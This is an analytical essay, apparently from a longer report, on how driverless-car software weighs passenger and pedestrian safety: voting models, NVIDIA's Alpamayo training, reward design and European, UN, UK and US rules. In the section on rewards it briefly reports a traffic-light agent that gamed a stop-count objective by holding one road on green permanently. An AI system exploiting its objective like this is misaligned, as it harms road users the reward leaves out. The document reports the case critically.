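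In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) take into account how much an action affects each objective. Drivers approaching a simulated traffic light vote for the objective it should pursue, such as fewer stops or shorter waits, and a separate network scores each action on each objective. Suppose six drivers vote for fewer stops and four for shorter waits. Leaving the light unchanged scores 0.55 on stops and 0.1 on waits, and switching it scores 0.45 and 0.9. Under majority voting, only stops count, so the light stays as it is. Under proportional voting, which weights each objective by its share of the vote, leaving the light unchanged scores 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37 and switching it scores 0.63. The light therefore switches, as the minority would prefer, because switching improves the score on waits much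 more than it lowers the score on stops.

Only drivers on the incoming lanes vote in this system, so a pedestrian at the kerb would have no say. For a car, setting a limit on each person's risk before any vote looks like better protection. The vote would then choose only among options that keep everyone within that limit. Noothigattu and colleagues want something similar, with ethical and legal principles added over time and the vote used only where those principles give no answer.

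### Features a car cannot sense

The voting model includes weights for athletes, doctors, executives and pregnant women. A car can't recognise most of these from the road, and in Tempe the software never classified a woman with a bicycle as a pedestrian. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should count. Without such features, the model has little left except the number of people, whether they are inside the car, and perhaps whether they are crossing legally.

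The model lacks the information a planner has about probabilities and injuries, because every outcome in the Moral Machine is a certain death. A weight could simply be multiplied by a probability, but people might not consider a one in two chance of death half as bad as a certain one. The system therefore can't make ordinary decisions such as whether to slow down for somebody who might step out.

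### What a network copies from human drivers

Recorded driving includes a great many of those ordinary decisions. NVIDIA has published much of how it trains Alpamayo, the model in the end-to-end half of its driving system. *Training Cars to Reason* describes the training data as 80,000 hours of video and vehicle motion, labelled with reasons for the driver's actions.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes two training objectives. The language part learns to reproduce the recorded reasoning, and the action part learns to reproduce the recorded movement. Training for the action part mixes the recorded action with random noise and teaches the network the change that turns the noise into the recorded action. If the noise is +1 and the recorded action is −2, the target is a change of −3. Neither objective measures danger to anyone at this stage, so a network that perfectly copies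 a driver speeding past a crossing gets a perfect score.

Suppose that when somebody is waiting at a crossing, seven in ten recorded drivers carry on at 13 m/s and three stop. A network that reproduces the recordings faithfully will carry on about seven times in ten, even where the law requires it to stop. A cruder network that learned the average would pass at about 9 m/s, which none of the drivers did. Imitation is in effect also a vote, but it counts only drivers' choices and leaves out pedestrians' preferences.

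Developers can select the recordings. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes annotators watching two seconds of a clip to identify what might matter, such as a pedestrian in the car's path. They watch the next six seconds and discard the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they record the driver's decision and the reason for it. A second annotator checks each label, and auditors review 10 to 20 per cent of them. This should remove clips of drivers speeding through an occupied crossing, but it is less likely to remove a clip of someone passing a queue outside a school at 17 mph, which can be legal and looks unremarkable if no child runs out.

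The choice of which moments to label also matters. In the main category for pedestrians and cyclists, the labelled moment is half a second before the driver slows down or moves over for them, so there is no such moment to label when a driver should have slowed but didn't. Another category, "No yield to VRUs" (vulnerable road users), covers people who seem to want to cross but wait because the car has priority or they are letting it pass. On video, a person letting a car pass looks much like a person who has given up on drivers stopping. If annotators mistake the second for the first, the network learns that the driver was right to keep going.

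People verified only about a tenth of the labelled data. For the rest, NVIDIA used language models such as GPT-5 to work out, from the video and the driver's later movements, which factors explained what the driver did. NVIDIA also had GPT-5 grade 2,000 of the labels through true-or-false questions, and its grades agreed with human ones 92 per cent of the time. That is good evidence that the grading works, but GPT-5 was checking whether the stated reason fits the manoeuvre, not whether the driver should have given the pedestrian more room.

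### How a reward sets the exchange rate

After imitation, NVIDIA trains the model further by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and is adjusted to earn a higher reward. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, the aim for Alpamayo-R1 is to improve the model's reasoning and make its actions consistent with that reasoning. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and also went through reinforcement learning. NVIDIA (2026) launched it in June, together with a training system called AlpaGym. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains that every braking or steering choice in AlpaGym changes the simulated scene. A model can therefore learn from the consequences of driving differently from the human in the recording.

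The weights in the reward determine what the network learns. In an invented example, suppose the car gains 1 point for every second it saves and loses 100,000 points for hitting a pedestrian. Driving past a row of parked cars at full speed instead of half speed saves 4 seconds but raises the chance of hitting someone from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 100,000. The average loss from collisions is then 1 point at full speed and 0.17 at half speed. Slowing down avoids a loss of 0.83 points but gives up 4, so the network learns to drive fast. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian would have to exceed 480,000 points before slowing down scored higher.

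Even a large enough penalty works only if the network encounters it in training. In 10,000 simulated passes at full speed, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets hit, so the network would mostly learn that driving at full speed carries no penalty. Developers can make pedestrians step out more often in simulation, and doing so 100 times as often reduces the penalty needed from 480,000 to 4,800 points. The frequency of danger in training therefore changes the car's priorities, as the reward weights do, so publishing the reward alone wouldn't reveal those priorities.

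A reward can also leave out harm to some road users. Korecki and colleagues trained a traffic light to minimise the number of stops, and it learned to keep one road on green permanently. Vehicles on the other road waited forever, but each counted as only one stop.

### Adjusting the model with human ratings

Engineers can derive the reward from people's judgments instead of writing it by hand, a method called preference-based reinforcement learning. Raters might compare two clips of the same street and pick the one with the better driving. The software then fits a reward that predicts their choices, much as the voting system fits each voter's weights, and engineers train the network to increase that reward. Under the voting model's formula, if raters prefer a clip at 12 m/s to one at 6 m/s in 69 per cent of comparisons, the faster clip's reward is half a point higher.

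Ratings can capture things that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether a car seems to be forcing its way through a crossing. They capture small risks less well. In almost every clip nobody steps out, so driving past faster looks just as safe and saves time. Showing raters the view from the pavement, or telling them how often someone steps out there, would probably change their ratings. Korecki and colleagues add that the model learns one fixed set of preferences in training, so it won't adapt if people's views change.

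### Putting the dilemma to a language model

Researchers have also given driving dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine to general-purpose language models and compared the answers with people's. These studies test what a model writes in response to a described dilemma. The model doesn't have to find pedestrians in a camera image, estimate whether they will move, or brake in time.

The test is only slightly more informative for a model that does drive. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how the model writes out readable reasoning before generating a trajectory. The action part draws on the language part's internal data, so the reasoning can influence the movement. But the model learned to move from recorded driving, and sensible reasoning about a pedestrian doesn't guarantee that it will choose a suitable speed. Its standing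 instruction also requires "safe and accurate actions" without defining whose safety counts or how much delay is acceptable to protect it.

Language models influence the car more directly through the training labels. When GPT-5 labels a clip, it ranks the factors behind the driver's decision and drops the minor ones. If it tended to drop people waiting at the kerb, Alpamayo would learn from thousands of examples in which they had no bearing on the decision. Comparing GPT-5's labels with human labels for those scenes would be more useful than asking it about runaway cars.

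### Measuring the gap between car and public

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a score for how far a group of people and machines pull in different directions. For each issue, they take the probability that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals and multiply it by the geometric mean of the weights those two give the issue. They then average over all issues. One of their examples is a self-driving car that meets an unexpected pedestrian, with eight issues in all, four of which appear here:

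| Event to avoid | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Geometric mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Driving at an inappropriate speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The car's weights come from the penalties in CARLA, a driving simulator, and Kierans and colleagues estimated the pedestrian's weights themselves, so neither set measures a real car or public opinion. The weight of 0.01 for speed would make sense if the penalty were only for driving too slowly. Otherwise it is hard to believe, because a pedestrian's risk depends so much on speed.

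The score also doesn't measure the apparent gap between the two weights in the first row. If engineers raised the car's weight from 0.50 to 0.99, to match the pedestrian's, the geometric mean would rise from 0.70 to 0.99, raising that issue's score by 41 per cent. The formula treats a conflict as worse when the issue is important to both sides. That is reasonable for two people in a dispute, but here both sides share the goal of avoiding a collision, and the team assumed some level of conflict over how to avoid it. Even with the maximum conflict and equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, the overall score is only about 0.11 out of a possible 0.5, because most issues have low weights. The plain difference in the last column is more useful for comparing a car's priorities with the public's.

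*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores a car's possible trajectories from the perspectives of a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. In its simulated scene, the car is behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal, with no oncoming traffic. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. The policymaker's score falls as the car leaves its lane, the driver's falls the longer the car is stuck, and the cyclist's falls if the car comes too close or follows for too long. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap gets the highest total and staying behind gets the lowest. Small changes in the weights can change which option scores highest.

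The scoring ranks a close, illegal pass first, which should raise doubts about the method. The cyclist's score drops by only 18 per cent for each metre the car is inside the comfortable distance, and the method averages that score over the whole trajectory. If the car is a metre too close for one second out of ten, the cyclist's average falls from 1 to 0.98. The Munich planner uses the highest risk at any moment instead of an average, so a brief danger isn't diluted. The framework's "balance function" is meant to prevent anyone's interests from being ignored, but it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same factor. It therefore can't change which trajectory wins unless somebody's weight is zero, in which case all of them tie.

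Suryana and colleagues don't endorse illegal overtaking and acknowledge having no method for setting the weights. Their most useful idea is to infer from a car's choices which weights would explain them. An inspector could do this without access to the source code. If a car regularly waits up to 5 seconds to give a pedestrian another half metre, but squeezes past when the wait is longer, it treats a metre of clearance as worth 10 seconds of waiting. Residents could say in a survey how long a wait they would accept for the same clearance. If they would accept 30 seconds per metre, the car's weighting differs from theirs by 20 seconds per metre, a figure that engineers can act on.

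### Who decides, and how to correct a mistake

| Method | Who sets the priorities | What outsiders can inspect | How to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The voters, and whoever chooses the features | The averaged weights | Change a weight or hold a new vote |
| Imitation | The recorded drivers, and whoever selects and labels the clips | Recordings and labels, if published | Add or remove clips and retrain |
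| Reward | The engineers who write it and design the simulation | The formula and scenarios, if published | Change either and retrain |
| Ratings | The raters, and whoever chooses the clips | The comparisons, if published | Collect new ratings and retrain |

Voting is the easiest method to inspect, since a reader can see from 23 numbers whether a passenger's death counts for more than a pedestrian's, but cars rarely have to choose between the two. The learned methods cover everyday driving, but nobody can read their priorities from 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use along with training recipes and datasets, so outsiders can check whether the data has too few clips of drivers slowing down for people at the kerb. They still have to test the finished model in such scenes to find out what it learned.

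Correcting a learned model is also less predictable. Anyone can calculate the effect of changing one weight in the voting model, but retraining a network to leave more room for cyclists could also change how it treats school buses. Waymo's August 2025 software release had a side effect of this kind. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests for all other road users after each correction. In the meantime, an independent checker can enforce a minimum clearance.

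The methods work better together. Residents could state how much delay they would accept for more clearance or a lower speed near a school, a question they can understand and whose answer a planner can use. Engineers could set the reward to match, and inspectors could measure whether the car behaves accordingly. For the Santa Monica queue, that would mean asking residents about a three-second delay, training the car to accept that delay, and then timing the car to check.

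## What laws and ethics commissions require

Residents can choose only among answers that the law permits. German and European law forbid a car from choosing between people by age or sex when a death is unavoidable, and a European regulation forbids it from ranking the safety of people outside the car below that of its passengers. These laws don't specify how long a car should wait to give a pedestrian more room, although ordinary traffic rules sometimes specify how much room it must give.

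### Germany's commission and the statute that followed

In June 2017 an ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 7 ranks people above animals and property, so a car must accept damage to another vehicle if that avoids injuring someone. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Rule 9 also forbids those who take part in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who don't.

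Suppose a car can't stop in time to avoid two people who have stepped into its lane, but could swerve onto a pavement where one person is standing. Swerving would injure fewer people, but the last sentence of rule 9 forbids it because the person on the pavement had no part in the danger. If all three were crossing the road, a program that reduced the number of injuries might be allowed. The commission's members didn't fully agree on how far such a program could go in counting injuries.

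The rule is harder to apply to passengers. They help create the risk by riding, which suggests that the car mustn't hit a bystander to save them. But the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica had run into the road, and the commission offered no test for whether that made her "involved". It also held that engineers can't program a car to choose between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. For everyday driving, it asked that cars drive defensively, anticipate hazards and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

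The commission could only advise, but Parliament made part of its advice binding in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The section took effect in July 2021 and covers driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if the choice is between lives, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The section doesn't include the commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people, so the pavement case depends on general traffic and criminal law.

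Under Section 1e, if the planner could continue the trip only by breaking a traffic rule, the car must also go into a minimal risk state and propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it. This works when a van blocks the lane and the car would have to cross a solid line to pass. It does not help when a pedestrian steps out, because the supervisor could not respond in time.

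### The European regulation

An expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Bonnefon, reported in September 2020 that no category of road user should face more risk than under human driving, and that cars should adapt to vulnerable road users rather than the reverse. The group thought a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash could be ethical if it followed from the way the car distributes risk at all times, which is roughly how the Munich planner works.

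The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* is binding and governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that run in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, or in car parks. In normal driving, the car must give "the highest priority to the protection of human life". In emergencies, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics, and protecting people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting those inside. Its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should also account for how vulnerable the people involved are.

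The rule against subordination excludes a planner that gives a passenger's risk twice the weight of a pedestrian's. But it would allow all three manoeuvres in the earlier example, even though the pedestrian's risk ranges from 1 to 5 per cent across them, because each can follow from a rule that gives her at least as much weight as the passenger.

The rule also appears under emergency operation, so it doesn't clearly cover the half metre of space a car leaves a cyclist on an ordinary street. The requirement to give human life the highest priority does cover ordinary driving, but it can't be a strict ranking, because all driving puts life at some risk and the car could then never drive.

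The definition of "unreasonable risk" also leaves a gap, since it compares the *overall* risk to occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle. If an authority reads this literally, a fleet that injures more pedestrians than human drivers do could pass because it injures far fewer people overall, even though it would fail the expert group's test.

One clause deals with a direct conflict between passenger and pedestrian safety. If a vehicle carries standing or unbelted passengers and no specific traffic rule applies, its acceleration or braking may not exceed 2.4 m/s², though it "might be appropriate" to exceed this in an emergency. A shuttle at 12 m/s needs 30 metres to stop at that rate and 9 metres at 8 m/s². If hard braking has a one in 50 chance of injuring each standing passenger, and an injury counts the same for everyone, then with one standing passenger it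 prevents more injuries than it causes once the chance of otherwise hitting a pedestrian exceeds 2 per cent. With ten, the threshold is 20 per cent. The manufacturer has to decide what chance of hitting a pedestrian justifies hard braking.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (3 March 2026) leaves these priorities unchanged and adds rules for automated valet parking. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the car can detect and react to. This definition is circular, so a car whose sensors miss a crawling toddler could pass a test that uses a larger dummy, although hitting the toddler would still break the rule against collisions.

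### The UN regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation creates common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

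The regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement on 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. The United States isn't a party to the agreement.

Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes the regulation's central principle as requiring the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to create no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. The principle does not rank the two groups.

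The forum also prepared a global technical regulation under a separate agreement. The draft, as quoted by the law firm Sidley, requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's 2018 software would have failed the second requirement because it ruled out hard braking when that could only reduce the severity of a crash, not prevent it. The draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, and "severity" could mean the passengers' injuries, the pedestrian's, or both combined.

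Much therefore depends on what "competent and careful" means. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase, and would not presume that any approach is better than another. According to GlobalAutoRegs, delegates were still considering revised guidance in September.

The outcome of a case like the one in Santa Monica could depend on the method used to judge the car. A company that used a simulated driver such as NIEON would compare only the car's reaction with the simulated driver's. A driving examiner would also assess how the car drove beforehand, and might fail it for passing a school queue at 17 mph.

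### Britain's draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024 and requires a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers must consider when they authorise a vehicle. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, includes a draft statement with ten principles. Consultation on the draft was due to close on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

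Under Principle 6, cars should minimise risk to occupants and other road users and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, such as children, older adults and disabled people. This is compatible with the European ban on weighing personal characteristics, which applies when a car must choose between lives. A car that slows down more for a child at the kerb is instead responding to the chance that the child will run out.

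The word "disproportionate" weakens principle 6. A company could argue that injuring a few more pedestrians is proportionate if it prevents far more injuries among occupants. The UK Government seems to want something stricter, since it wrote in its commentary that better road safety overall shouldn't come at the expense of any group. Adding that sentence to the principle would remove the doubt.

Principle 1 may do more for pedestrians than either. Under it, cars should follow the Highway Code as well as traffic law, and the Code contains advice as well as legal duties. Its advice includes leaving at least 2 metres when passing a pedestrian walking in the road, and waiting behind if that isn't possible. The car in the earlier example, whose weights let it pass at 1 metre to save a few seconds, would be ignoring that advice.

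### The United States and China

In *Rules of the Road*, Raviv (2026) finds that no federal law or regulation governs how autonomous vehicles operate in the United States. Federal regulators collect crash reports and can seek recalls after a defect appears, as they did with Cruise and Waymo, but they don't approve a car's priorities beforehand.

State traffic codes still apply to self-driving cars. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022) cites the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that states draw on. The code requires every driver to take "due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian", whatever its other provisions allow. A green light therefore doesn't excuse hitting a pedestrian who crosses against a red one if due care would have prevented the collision.

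California also has a permit system, and under rules introduced in 2018, a manufacturer must certify that its car obeys traffic law except where breaking it is necessary for the safety of the occupants or other road users. The exception allows a car to cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian, which a planner that always puts the law first would not do. It could also cover breaking the law to protect the passengers, and it doesn't rank the two groups. Since July 2026, state law has also let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

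China published a recommended national standard for automated driving systems, GB/T 44721, in 2024, and its industry ministry has since worked on a compulsory one. The recommended standard covers general capabilities such as detecting and responding to hazards. It doesn't specify how to weigh passengers' safety against pedestrians'.

### What manufacturers still decide

Traffic codes partly determine how risk is ordinarily divided among road users, and their rules differ. A driver overtaking a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres in a German town but only 3 feet, about 0.9 metres, in California. In the earlier example with a pedestrian, half a metre of clearance changed the chance of a collision about seventeenfold, so a manufacturer that uses the legal minimum everywhere will expose cyclists in California to much more danger than those in German towns.

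The rules are less specific about how fast a car may pass places where people could be hidden. The European regulation requires anticipatory behaviour around vulnerable road users who are hidden from view, but neither it nor the British principles give a speed for passing a row of parked vans. A manufacturer can comply on paper with a wide range of speeds, as long as the car stays under the limit and the manufacturer can call its driving careful.

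The order of lesser rules is also mostly unsettled. Britain's principles are numbered but not ranked. If a car brakes sharply because a child is wavering at the kerb, it responds to a hazard (principle 3) but may surprise the driver behind (principle 5). D'Amato and colleagues propose an order for such conflicts: the car first meets its duty of care to every road user, then actively avoids harm, and then follows the traffic code. Under this order, a car may cross a solid line into an empty lane to avoid a pedestrian, but it may not swerve into an oncoming vehicle, because that would breach its duty to the people inside.

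Regulators also let manufacturers decide which subsystem takes priority. The European regulation requires a car that has been in an accident to aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the "safest possible place". The car can't resume normal driving until its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that doing so is safe. These rules might not have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the woman, because it did so while pulling over, which was itself the minimal risk manoeuvre, and a self-check would not necessarily have caught a fault. To rule out such a design, the regulation would have to forbid any movement after a collision until somebody has accounted for the people nearby.

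### Writing the priorities down in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UN regulation relies on one, and it could record the choices that the law leaves open. Here are four entries that an imaginary robotaxi company might write:

| Choice | Recorded priority | Evidence | Reason to reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
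| Passing a pedestrian in the road | At least 2 metres; otherwise wait | Clearances in replayed encounters | Any pass below 2 metres |
| Passing a queue outside a school | 10 mph, at a cost of about three seconds | Simulated children running out at different speeds | A child appears faster than assumed |
| Planner against emergency brake | The brake prevails, even if it can only soften the impact | Track tests; rate of rear-end crashes | More rear-end injuries than predicted |
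| Moving after a collision | Only after a person has checked around and under the car | Tests with deliberately wrong object labels | The car moves without that check |

The company would also need a figure for the whole fleet. The 3,000 cars in the earlier example pass pedestrians 219 million times a year. If the company accepts at most one pedestrian injury crash a year, the average chance per pass must be at most one in 219 million. If the cars met that target, the chance of four or more such crashes in a year would be only about 2 per cent, so it would be reasonable to review the whole argument after a fourth crash.

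To get European approval, a manufacturer must define its acceptance criteria and explain the car's software architecture, how the car handles failures, and when it requests help from a remote operator. The manufacturer doesn't have to state separate acceptance criteria for passengers and pedestrians. Requiring separate criteria would expose a trade-off between the two groups' safety that an overall figure can hide.

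A safety case can still rigorously show that a car meets the wrong target. For example, an auditor can check that the car waits up to 30 seconds for more clearance without asking whether 30 seconds is enough. Raviv would combine the safety case with objective performance requirements and extensive simulation, which would at least prevent each company from setting all its own tests. Publishing the priorities would also help, because residents could then see the figures and object to them.

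### Mercedes-Benz and "the one in the car"

In October 2016 *Car and Driver* quoted Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, as saying that if a car can definitely save one person, it should save that one: "Save the one in the car." After an outcry, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, said he had been misquoted. It added that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that favouring one person over another would be illegal in Germany.

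Von Hugo argued that the software can control what happens to the car's passengers, but that there is no certainty that people outside will survive if it sacrifices the car. This has some force, but belts and airbags make passengers more likely to survive a crash. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian leaves the passenger unhurt and gives the pedestrian a 30 per cent chance of survival, while steering into a wall gives the passenger an 80 per cent chance and the pedestrian 90 per cent. Choosing the option in which the passenger is certain to survive would save 1.3 people on average, while steering into the wall would save 1.7.

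A rule of always saving the passenger first would now conflict with the European regulation. But Daimler's denial addressed only the question von Hugo had been asked, which was about whom to save in a crash. A company that sincerely refuses to weigh lives in a crash still chooses how close its cars pass to cyclists in everyday driving.

### Who should decide

The best argument for letting manufacturers decide is that they understand what their cars can detect and do, and can correct a mistake across a whole fleet within days. D'Amato and colleagues add that legislatures and courts have already decided how to balance safety and mobility, so developers only need to translate that balance into driving behavior, with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". This is persuasive for flagrant dilemmas. But a developer who turns "reasonable and prudent" into a speed for passing parked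 vans is still choosing how to balance safety and mobility, and a court may not review that choice until somebody has been hurt. Manufacturers also have a financial reason to favor passengers, who pay them, over pedestrians.

Owners could decide instead, using the "ethical knob" that Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017. It would let the user choose a setting between protecting passengers and protecting others, with impartiality in the middle. Human drivers already choose how much danger to accept for themselves, and a parent of grown children may prefer to take a risk rather than impose it on a child in the street. But the European rule would forbid settings that favor passengers in emergencies, and an owner who chose to favor others would also be choosing for any other passengers. A robotaxi has no owner on board to set the knob. The names of the settings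 could also mislead an owner, as the names of Evans and colleagues' two profiles do at high speed.

A regulator can bind every company to the same rules, which removes the commercial advantage of favouring passengers. It could set the highest-priority rules and leave the rest to manufacturers. However, early rules may be badly chosen. The UK Government rejected a numerical safety target because small fleets can't yet produce enough crash data and because collision statistics arrive too late for authorisation. Those are good reasons not to require, say, 80 per cent fewer collisions before a car is approved, but they don't apply to a minimum clearance or a maximum speed past a school queue, which an inspector can measure quickly on a test track.

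Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021), in *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, want a more democratic debate. They argue that road rules have long favoured cars, often after little discussion, and that specialists now shape the rules for driverless cars in the language of technical standards. Software could also turn advice that human drivers treat flexibly into fixed rules. Britain's first principle would do this to the Highway Code, which could help or harm pedestrians depending on how generous the Code is to them in a given situation.

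The usual objections to public debate are that it is slow and that drivers may outvote pedestrians, though fixed protections, such as Germany's ban on choosing whom to protect by age, can limit what a vote decides. A public process also needs a question that people can answer. Britain held six workshops for its research on the safety standard, and participants readily described careful driving as behaviour, such as choosing a suitable speed and anticipating hazards. Its consultation then asked whether people agreed with ten general principles, when it could have asked about specific behaviour, such as how long a car should wait behind someone walking in the road.
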